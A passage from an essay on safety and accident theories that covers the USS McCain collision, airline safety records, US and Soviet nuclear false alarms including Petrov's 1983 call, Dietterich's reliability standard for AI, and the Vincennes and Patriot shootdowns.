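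The crew meant to move control of the engines to a second console on the bridge, the lee helm, but moved the steering there too by mistake. The helmsman thought the steering had failed. The ship needed some right rudder to hold its course, and with nobody applying it, the ship began to turn left. The lee helmsman was then ordered to slow down. The throttles for the two propellers were not linked on his touch screen, so he slowed only the left one, which tightened the turn. Sailors at the emergency steering position in the stern also briefly put the rudder to the left. The McCain and the tanker collided at 5:24 a.m., killing ten of the destroyer's sailors and injuring 48.

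Nothing on the ship had broken. Much as at Three Mile Island, several small problems combined and a misleading display hid them from the crew, who this time had only minutes to respond. Perrow could reasonably count the collision as a system accident.

But the crew could probably have avoided the accident by pressing one button, which would have returned steering to the helmsman. The NTSB found that the probable cause was poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. According to the US Navy, nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to work the console after a steering failure. The captain had also disregarded advice from three of his officers to bring in the special team for confined waters in good time. Nobody was monitoring what the lee helmsman did with the throttles, whereas on a carrier a dozen people might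 have been listening.

So a defender of high-reliability theory can answer that the McCain lacked everything the theory recommends. That defense is weak if theorists only discover what was missing after each accident. The patient-safety foundation APSF (2003) published an article about the submarine USS Greeneville, whose sonar operator and flight control technician had not questioned their captain. The article concluded that the ship had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If reliability can fall that quickly, a ship's good record is little assurance that it is still safe.

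Thirty years before the McCain's collision, however, the theory's founders had named the danger. In 1987 they watched the Navy cut a carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, and saw the risks to the crew rise. They warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation that hated to admit it wasn't ready. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that the destroyer Fitzgerald hit a container ship two months before the McCain's collision, killing seven sailors. The Navy judged both collisions preventable, along with a third between the cruiser Lake Champlain and a fishing boat. The cross-checking used on carriers' flight decks had not reached the bridges of these ships.

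The equipment was partly to blame too. The steering system was running in a backup mode that let a sailor at one console take control without the agreement of the sailor at the other, and the NTSB found that the touch-screen design made the crew's mistakes more likely. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put mechanical controls back on its destroyers, starting in summer 2020, according to Professional Mariner. The carrier crews of the 1980s had been more conservative. They kept some records in grease pencil alongside sophisticated radar, and changed a working method only after some unit had shown at sea that the new one was better.

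### Eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights

Airliners challenge Perrow's theory more than carriers do, because he classed aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems. According to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), the world's airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, which killed 394 people aboard. The average from 2021 to 2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier. At the 2021–2025 rate, about seven fatal accidents would be expected in 38.7 million flights, and the chance of eight or more is about 39 percent, so the 2025 total is not alarming.

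At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 15,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. Worldwide, a fatal accident still happens every seven or eight weeks.

Three Mile Island left open whether better-run companies have fewer accidents, and IATA's figures also offer some evidence on this. In 2025 its member airlines had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, and other airlines had 3.09. Members must pass a safety audit, and they fly in the same skies with much the same technology as other airlines, so organisation probably explains some of this fourfold gap. But turboprops had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets, and airlines in poorer countries often use worse airports. Nobody can say how much of the gap comes from good management without allowing for these differences.

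The evidence on learning from accidents is also mixed. International rules require countries to investigate air accidents and publish what they find, but countries completed only 63 percent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023.

| Region | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 | Accident reports completed, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9.37 | 19% |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 2.26 | 81% |
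| Latin America and Caribbean | 2.02 | 60% |
| North America | 1.33 | 78% |
| Europe | 1.11 | 75% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1.01 | 67% |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.99 | 68% |
| North Asia | 0.18 | 67% |

Africa completes the fewest accident reports and has by far the most accidents per flight. The other regions don't follow this pattern, and the one that completes the most reports has the second-worst accident rate. Airlines could still be learning from accidents, since a published report helps airlines everywhere, but completing its own reports isn't enough to make a region safe.

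### Downer's explanation

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks the airliners' record should astonish us. In his essay *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he argues that engineers who want a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours must understand everything that could happen to it in that time. To reach 100,000 hours, they must also anticipate conditions ten times rarer, and so on. Eventually, something nobody thought to test for causes a failure. Downer calls these failures "rational accidents", because the engineers had good reasons for their mistaken beliefs and because it is rational to expect such mistakes.

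He puts the average time between failures of an airliner's critical systems at more than a billion hours. To show this by testing, with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand test aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years.

Rational accidents are a broader category than Perrow's system accidents, since a single wrong belief about how a metal ages could cause one without any interaction between failures. There is also more hope of preventing them. Once investigators find the wrong belief, engineers can fix the problem in every aircraft of that type, whereas a freak combination of small failures may never happen the same way again.

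Downer argues that airliners became safe because manufacturers kept much the same basic design for decades, and the industry investigated its crashes and close calls even when the findings were expensive or embarrassing. Manufacturers delayed or gave up tempting innovations in materials and layout, so aircraft of similar design flew for an enormous number of hours. A stable design matters because the lessons of an old crash may not apply to a new kind of aircraft.

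With this method, much of the improvement in safety came from accidents that killed passengers on earlier aircraft. In a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer notes that commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's traffic would produce more than 7,000 fatal accidents a year. Society could bear the deaths because one crash kills a few hundred people at most.

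Few other dangerous technologies are used enough for engineers to learn from experience this way. If an average flight lasts two hours, airliners fly nearly 80 million hours a year. The world's nuclear power reactors had run for a total of about 166 million hours by the end of 2021, which airliners match in little more than two years. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer concludes that aviation's practices transfer poorly to other fields, and that understanding why airliners rarely crash should make people doubt the safety of other supposedly "ultra-reliable" technologies.

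His account explains the record better than high-reliability theory alone. He agrees that culture matters, since regulators cannot define exactly when a change to an aircraft is minor, and companies must judge this honestly even when it goes against their commercial interest. But even with a good culture, a new technology does not have a billion hours of service behind it.

Downer worries that Boeing has lost this culture. In January 2024 a panel blew out of one of its 737 MAX 9 airliners in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. He finds this more ominous than an obscure failure, because checking bolts is easy. He also blames avoidable design faults for the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Both happened between the two periods that IATA compares, so IATA's improving average doesn't include them. Downer admits that the sample is small, and the decline he fears would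 take years to show up in the accident figures.

### Reliable parts and safe systems

The McCain's steering gear responded correctly to its controls, and the ship still hit a tanker. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks neither theory explains cases like this well, because both treat reliability and safety as the same thing. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm. A lift that stops whenever its door sensor gives a doubtful reading is unreliable but safe, and a well-made bomb is reliable but unsafe. People can also be reliable in ways that make a system less safe, such as by consistently meeting a production target at the expense of safety.

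Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also criticise Perrow's chart. They point out that aircraft and nuclear weapons are in its most dangerous corner, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. They add that mining ranks low for complexity and coupling but has always been dangerous. Perrow can answer the point about mining, because he was predicting system accidents, not accidents in general. Leveson and colleagues also count chemical plants as manufacturing, which is low on the chart, although Perrow put them in the dangerous corner.

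Their objection about circular reasoning is harder to answer. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some systems on the chart partly by how often they had accidents. If he used a system's safety record to place it, the chart can't then explain that record. Leveson and colleagues would classify each design separately, since two reactors can differ greatly in complexity and coupling. They also criticize the case made by Perrow's rivals, because they find no agreed way to decide whether a plane crash confirms his view or the fall in crashes confirms the rival one. They see the same problem in the nuclear near misses collected by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which readers can take as proof of good luck or of good defences.

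Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first list the harms to prevent and turn each into a constraint the system must never violate. They then ask who or what enforces each constraint, and what information that controller needs. A controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a picture of the system's current state. If the picture is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even when every part is working. On the McCain, one constraint would be that exactly one console steers the ship and everyone on the bridge knows which one. The touch screens did not enforce it. At Three Mile Island, the operators thought a relief valve was closed when it was open.

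Perrow's argument that parts can interact in limitless ways does not fully apply to this approach. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which save people even if nobody predicted why the ship would sink. Designers can also remove a danger by using a harmless material or a plug that fits only the right socket, and such changes often simplify a system. Perrow concentrated on redundancy, which Leveson and colleagues rank among the least effective and most expensive methods.

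The approach still depends on someone thinking of the right harms and giving controllers accurate information. It is also as vulnerable to hindsight as explanations based on bad management, so it deserves more credit for faults it finds before an accident than for those it identifies afterwards. A screen that silently takes over the steering is the kind of fault a careful analyst could have found on paper.

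### Dietterich's standard for AI

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), a short paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, applies the Berkeley research to organisations that use AI. It relies on a 1999 summary of what high-reliability organisations have in common. These organisations study every small failure and become suspicious when there are none. They include people with different kinds of expertise, so that someone will question the obvious explanation. A small group always knows the current state of operations, teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and stop the work.

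Dietterich wants the people and the AI system to meet this standard together. The software should monitor its own behaviour and its surroundings for anomalies, combine several different models so that one model's error does less damage, and pass problems it can't handle to a person. He argues that an organisation that can't become highly reliable should not deploy the software.

Dietterich's example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but they also got 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage this by having people check each alarm. He opposes building the same software into body cameras because it would make the same mistakes there, and an officer facing someone who may be armed would not have the slack to check them.

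He also proposes that AI systems monitor the people they work with for overconfidence or complacency, and have the power to halt operations. This has the same weakness as the face recognition. Suppose a team is dangerously overconfident in one hour out of 1,000, and the software detects 90 percent of those hours but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of the normal ones. About 92 percent of its alarms would be false, and the team would soon ignore the software or switch it off.

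Dietterich doesn't specify how low an organisation's accident rate must be, so managers who want to use a system could easily persuade themselves that they qualify. Applied honestly, his rule would still exclude many organisations, including any with training and supervision as poor as the McCain's.

### Which conditions survive in wartime

A navy can meet some of these conditions in war. It can train its crews beforehand if it is willing to pay for the time at sea. It can also keep overlapping checks, and Rochlin and colleagues observed that backups meant for battle damage often help with everyday safety. Sailors can keep their authority to stop a landing, but stopping is safe only when waiting is safe. A captain can cancel flying in bad weather during peacetime, but in war he may need the aircraft in the air to protect the ship.

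Rochlin and colleagues accepted that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime. Dulac and colleagues looked for figures comparing carrier accidents in peace and war and found none, so nobody knows how much of their reliability carriers keep in combat. The best reason to expect reliability to fall is that carriers lose slack in wartime.

The conditions behind the airliners' record are much harder for armed forces at war to meet. They change their equipment quickly because the enemy adapts to what has worked. Secrecy limits what they can share about their mistakes, and even civil investigations routinely take more than a year. Above all, they lack the airlines' experience, because major battles are rare and differ from one another, while airlines make tens of millions of similar flights a year.

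Unlike weather, an enemy also tries to make instruments give false readings. Airliners now encounter some of this interference near war zones. IATA's reports of jammed satellite navigation rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, and its reports of false GPS signals nearly tripled. Backup systems have kept flights safe so far, but the designers of those systems did not have to assume that someone was trying to bring the aircraft down.

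## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack, unlike airlines, have no real cases to learn from, only exercises and false alarms. They also have little time to think. In 1980, a Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine offshore could have arrived much sooner.

### Three levels of alarm

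The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, gathered warnings from satellites and ground radars. The satellites detected the heat of a missile's exhaust and the radars tracked the missile itself, so a real attack should have shown up on both. NORAD's computers sent the results to the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to NORAD and the other three command posts.

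Duty officers at the four posts discussed any suspicious signal in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. The US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, gave these counts:

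| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless signals and with changes to the sensors. The 147 possible threats come to about one every four days. NORAD estimated that faulty equipment also produced false messages two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these before June 1980. The Soviet Union published no comparable figures.

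The first of the four threat assessment conferences took place on 3 October 1979, after a radar misidentified a falling piece of a rocket as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". Odom's memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), noted that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer considered starting that call but held off.

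### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the way, according to the National Security Archive. NORAD had been testing software on the same computers that handled real warnings, and a simulated attack reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in March 1980 that engineers could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

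Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether the response went further. Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that bomber crews went to their planes. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a US military base, adds that the command centres notified the president.

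The defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave President Carter a different account that same month, in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. He wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had a department to defend, but he was writing in confidence to Carter, who would certainly have known if anyone had notified him. Brown's version deserves more trust than the later ones, at least on that point.

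The simulated data ran for three minutes. Within one minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. According to Brown, NORAD's own staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Brown wrote that the final verdict came less than six minutes after the first alarm, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight.

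Much of this looks like ordinary mismanagement. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate test centre that cost $16 million. Congress's auditors, the GAO, called the failure preventable in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. But according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days four months later. On 5 March a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real, and on 6 March staff at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. A general was monitoring each test, the staff recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted.

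### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too. The president's command plane taxied into position. The Pacific Command's plane took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

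Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had reported a missile, and the numbers differed from post to post and followed no sensible pattern.

The false alarm came from a safety check in which NORAD constantly sent the other posts a dummy message to make sure its lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff had no display of outgoing messages, so they could not see what the other posts were receiving.

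On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the system sent out another false attack warning. SAC's crews started their engines again, but this time the president's command plane did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The suspect chip did not fail again in later tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence reporting this.

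The June alarms come closer to a system accident than the November one. A broken chip, a badly chosen message format and NORAD's inability to see what it was sending combined to put a false attack on the screens. Any one of them alone would have done little. But the GAO judged these failures preventable too, and the main fixes were simple. NORAD changed the dummy message and installed a display of its outgoing messages.

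Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. The GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because a bomber with its engines running is still many steps from an attack. The greater worry was that Soviet officers would detect the American preparations and start their own. When reporters asked about this, an American official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

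Popular accounts often add a 3 a.m. phone call in which Odom told Brzezinski that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. Brzezinski was supposedly a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive placed this call in November 1979, and UPI (2019) also puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., but Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began just before 2:30 a.m. in Washington, and a chip writing twos over zeros could produce a number like 2,200, though not 250.

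### Petrov and the five missiles

The sensors were right in both American cases. In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, a sensor was wrong.

The 1983 false alarm came when some Soviet leaders feared a Western nuclear strike, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm. In 1981 the KGB had made it a "main objective" not to miss preparations for such a strike. On 1 September 1983, before the false alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

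Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

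Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He did not believe that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and the operators watching its images could not see a missile. Ground radars detected nothing either, but a missile from America would not have risen above their horizon until well into its half-hour flight. Petrov had to report before radar, the only fully independent check, could confirm or rule out an attack. He recalled thinking he had about a fifty-fifty chance of being right.

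The alarm and Petrov's part in it are well attested. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, confirmed both in the 1990s. Accounts of what Petrov saw and thought that night rely largely on interviews he gave years later.

Petrov's job was to report warnings to his superiors, and the general staff and political leaders would have decided how to respond. The popular story that he refused to press the button is therefore false. Russian diplomats said in 2006 that a launch would have required confirmation from several sources, so no one man could have started or prevented a war. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody can show that a different report from Petrov would have led to a launch. His good judgement still mattered, because frightened leaders would otherwise have had only a few minutes to decide, with a trusted officer telling them the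 attack was real.

American officials concluded that people must decide whether a warning leads to a launch. The United States and China endorsed this principle for AI in 2024. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that relied on people much less. If it lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could have it send launch orders to the missiles.

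The three alarms suggest that a person helps mainly by comparing the warning with other information. In November 1979, people watching NORAD's display had trouble at first, while those with direct lines from the sensors saw the problem within a minute. Petrov had little to go on except his idea of what a real attack would look like. That kind of reasoning also helped in June 1980, because the false attack looked odd. It was less useful in November 1979, because the screens showed an attack that programmers had designed to look real.

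### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear forces to test Perrow's theory against high-reliability theory. He chose them because they should have favoured high-reliability theory. They had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, and no such war had happened. If Perrow's theory held up there, it would probably hold up in less careful organisations.

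Both theories were consistent with the absence of a nuclear war, since Perrow had never said how soon an accident would come. Sagan therefore worked out what each theory implied about everyday operations, which he could check against the records.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other goals |
| Backups | Make the system safer | Add hidden interactions and can cause accidents |
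| Training | Prepares people for surprises | Cannot cover what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn from their errors | People hide or explain away errors to avoid blame |

Scott Sagan found many incidents that outsiders had never heard of. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin it was wired wrongly and gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

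Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape of such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon. Warning staff had therefore already confused a test with an attack seventeen years before the November alarm.

Sagan judged that the records supported Perrow's view better. He argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials avoided this conclusion by blaming a cheap chip or a careless individual. In 1985 the GAO found that false events had continued despite NORAD's fixes, which supports his argument.

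But NORAD did learn from the false alarm of November 1979, when it launched fighters, and it launched none in June 1980. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. A high-reliability theorist could fairly count that as success, because the aim is to stop errors from spreading as well as to prevent them.

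Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers who had studied the aircraft carriers, objected that Sagan had tested a straw-man version of their theory. He and his colleagues had described how a few organisations performed unusually well, and had never promised that the same methods would make any hazardous system safe. The objection is reasonable, and it means Sagan refuted a stronger theory than some of its supporters held.

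Sagan's incidents prove that dangerous interactions happened, but they don't show how often the safeguards would have failed to contain them. He was looking for failures in a huge organisation and was likely to find some, as lawyers find neglected warnings after a disaster. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, duty officers held 3,850 missile display conferences, and only four alarms went to the next level.

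### How backups can make things worse

Sagan's case against relying on redundancy holds up better. His best example is the nuclear-armed B-52 that SAC kept circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in the 1960s. If SAC lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or the equipment had broken down. On 21 January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

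The bomber was there to prevent a false alarm, but it could have caused a very convincing one. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded fully, SAC would have lost the radar and the bomber at the same moment, which is what it expected to see in a Soviet attack.

Human backups can also fail because each person may leave the checking to the others. Suppose one inspector, working alone, misses 1 fault in 10. Two equally careful, independent inspectors should together miss 1 in 100. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 4 in 10, together they miss 16 in 100, which is worse than one careful inspector.

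Sagan's third concern was that people who trust their backups will take more risks with the rest of the system, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Hart and Goldwater's report contains a mild example. They defended SAC's practice of starting bomber engines at the first sign of attack partly on the grounds that many later steps, all under senior control, were required before a nuclear mission. The practice may well have been acceptable, but an adversary watching the airfield would have seen the engines start without seeing the later checks.

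Adding a second sensor to a warning system can't reduce both false alarms and missed attacks at once. Suppose each of two independent sensors gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 and misses 1 attack in 100. If either sensor can trigger the response, the two miss only 1 attack in 10,000, but false alarms nearly double, to about 1 day in 500. If both must agree, they give a false alarm on only 1 day in a million, but they miss about 1 attack in 50. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data, a small delay that SAC accepted to reduce false alarms.

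Redundancy still worked in 1979 and 1980. The direct lines from the sensors bypassed NORAD's computers, so they revealed that both attacks were false.

### Why there has been no accidental nuclear war

The strongest objection to Sagan and Perrow is that no false alarm has ever started a nuclear war. Brown told Carter that the November alarm was reassuring overall, because the system had corrected its errors before they could spread. Sagan concluded from similar events that the system had been lucky.

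One reply is that the system had slack in the decision to fire. Starting engines and launching command planes are reversible. The United States also had missile submarines hidden at sea, which a surprise attack could not destroy, so a president could wait for proof and still retaliate. In Perrow's terms, warning was tightly coupled but the decision to fire was much looser. This probably explains a good deal, but it makes the theory almost impossible to disprove. If a war would have confirmed the theory and peace can always be explained by hidden slack, the theory predicts nothing. Its defenders need to say beforehand where the slack is. Blair did this for one change, arguing that the option to launch missiles while under attack, which entered American war plans in the late 1970s, weakened the safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

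The second reply is that avoiding an accidental war has been luck, which the record can partly test. The two sides have had missiles ready to launch at short notice for roughly 65 years. If the yearly chance of an accidental war had been 10 percent throughout, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 1 in 1,000. At 1 percent a year, it would have been 52 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10 percent but hardly any evidence against 1 percent, which would still mean a 63 percent chance of an accidental war over the next century.

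A third reply is that only survivors can count near misses. If an accidental war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any observer will find no such war in the record, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. John Leslie's firing squad analogy suggests that survival can still be evidence. A prisoner lives because all fifty marksmen miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss.

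A war in 1983 would probably have left many survivors, who would have known about it. Suppose a war would have halved the number of people alive today. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, a randomly chosen person alive today would still have only about a 0.2 percent chance of finding no accidental war in the record. If a war left just 1 person in 100, that chance would rise to about 10 percent. The survivors' argument therefore makes a large difference only if accidental wars kill nearly everyone.

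How close each near miss came to war depends on how many independent checks were left. Suppose five such checks must all fail before a serious false alarm leads to war, and each fails 1 time in 10. Then 1 alarm in 100,000 leads to war. With five such alarms a year, roughly the rate between October 1979 and June 1980, the risk over a century is about 0.5 percent.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the checks are independent. Most of the checks are people, and a political crisis affects them all at once, much as the flood at Fukushima reached all the generators. How much they doubt an alarm depends on how likely they think an attack is. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, then with 78 possible threats a year, as in 1979, only about 1 alarm in 78,000 is real. If the chance of an attack this week is 1 in 10, about 1 alarm in 16 is real. An officer is therefore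 right to take the same signal much more seriously in the second case.

Suppose each of the five checks fails half the time during a severe crisis. An alarm would then get past all five 1 time in 32. If there is one week of such crisis every decade, the ten crisis weeks in a century add about 3 percent to the century's risk, six times as much as all the calm years together. These figures are invented, but they show why a long record of handling alarms well in calm periods is weak evidence that they would be handled well in a crisis.

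The Moorestown alarm came on the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. The operators discovered their mistake only after the predicted time of the explosion in Florida had passed.

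## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, 1988 and 2003

A false alarm at NORAD had to get past several levels of officers before anyone could order a nuclear launch. Air defence leaves far less chance to catch a mistake, because the crew that sees a suspicious radar track may have to fire within minutes. American crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two friendly military jets in 2003. In all three cases a computer did much of the tracking and identification.

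### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook an approaching airliner, Iran Air flight 655, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

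The Vincennes had a combat system called Aegis, built mainly by the American company RCA. Aegis tracked aircraft, helped classify them and matched each target with a weapon. It could also automate most of the steps up to firing a missile. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The official investigation cleared him, but some later accounts say he had made the time pressure worse by chasing the speedboats.

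The investigators found that Aegis had supplied correct data. The airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding reviews several explanations for this mistake.

The simplest explanation is that the display made it easy to mistake a climbing aircraft for a descending one. It showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare readings from different times, in his head or on paper, in the middle of a battle. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had asked for a climb-or-descent indicator in the 1970s, and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. Jaffe accepts that RCA's managers had some good reasons to refuse. The display had little free space, operators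 already had a lot to read, and the radar's beam was too wide vertically to measure the rate of climb well. Another possibility is that someone read out the airliner's range, which was falling as it approached, as its altitude.

Another possible explanation for the crew's belief that the airliner was descending is that Aegis reused its track number. Aegis had labeled the airliner 4474, but a nearby American ship, the Sides, had entered it as 4131. Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to 4131 and then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes's crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received data on the descending Navy aircraft. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed this sequence in a 1992 thesis, but nobody has shown for certain that it happened.

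The official investigators put more weight on the crew's expectations. They thought the crew expected an Iranian attack and unconsciously read the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Later researchers blamed too much information and awkward displays instead. These explanations are compatible, since an operator who has to work out in his head whether an aircraft is climbing or descending can more easily see what he expects.

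The missing indicator is the best-established of these causes, but it cannot be the whole explanation because it was also missing on days when nothing went wrong. If Dotterway is right, the shootdown comes close to Perrow's idea of a system accident, because two ships' records interacted in a way the operators couldn't see and a sensible question got a misleading answer. But Nancy Roberts, who later studied the case with Dotterway, told Ding that the risks of automatic renumbering were well known. An alert whenever a number changed would have dealt with them.

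### What Patriot does by itself

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air defence missile system. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system's radar detects and identifies targets, and a computer control station manages the launch. The missile flies towards a calculated meeting point and uses its own radar to track the target at the end of its flight.

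In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless someone stops it, which puts the human on the loop. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks this logic suited Safeguard, which would have been used only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to confuse with one another.

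Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for an operator to handle each step. The Army was pleased with the results and came to rely on the automatic mode.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

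### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, the computer of a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers a radio signal with a code. They got no answer and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

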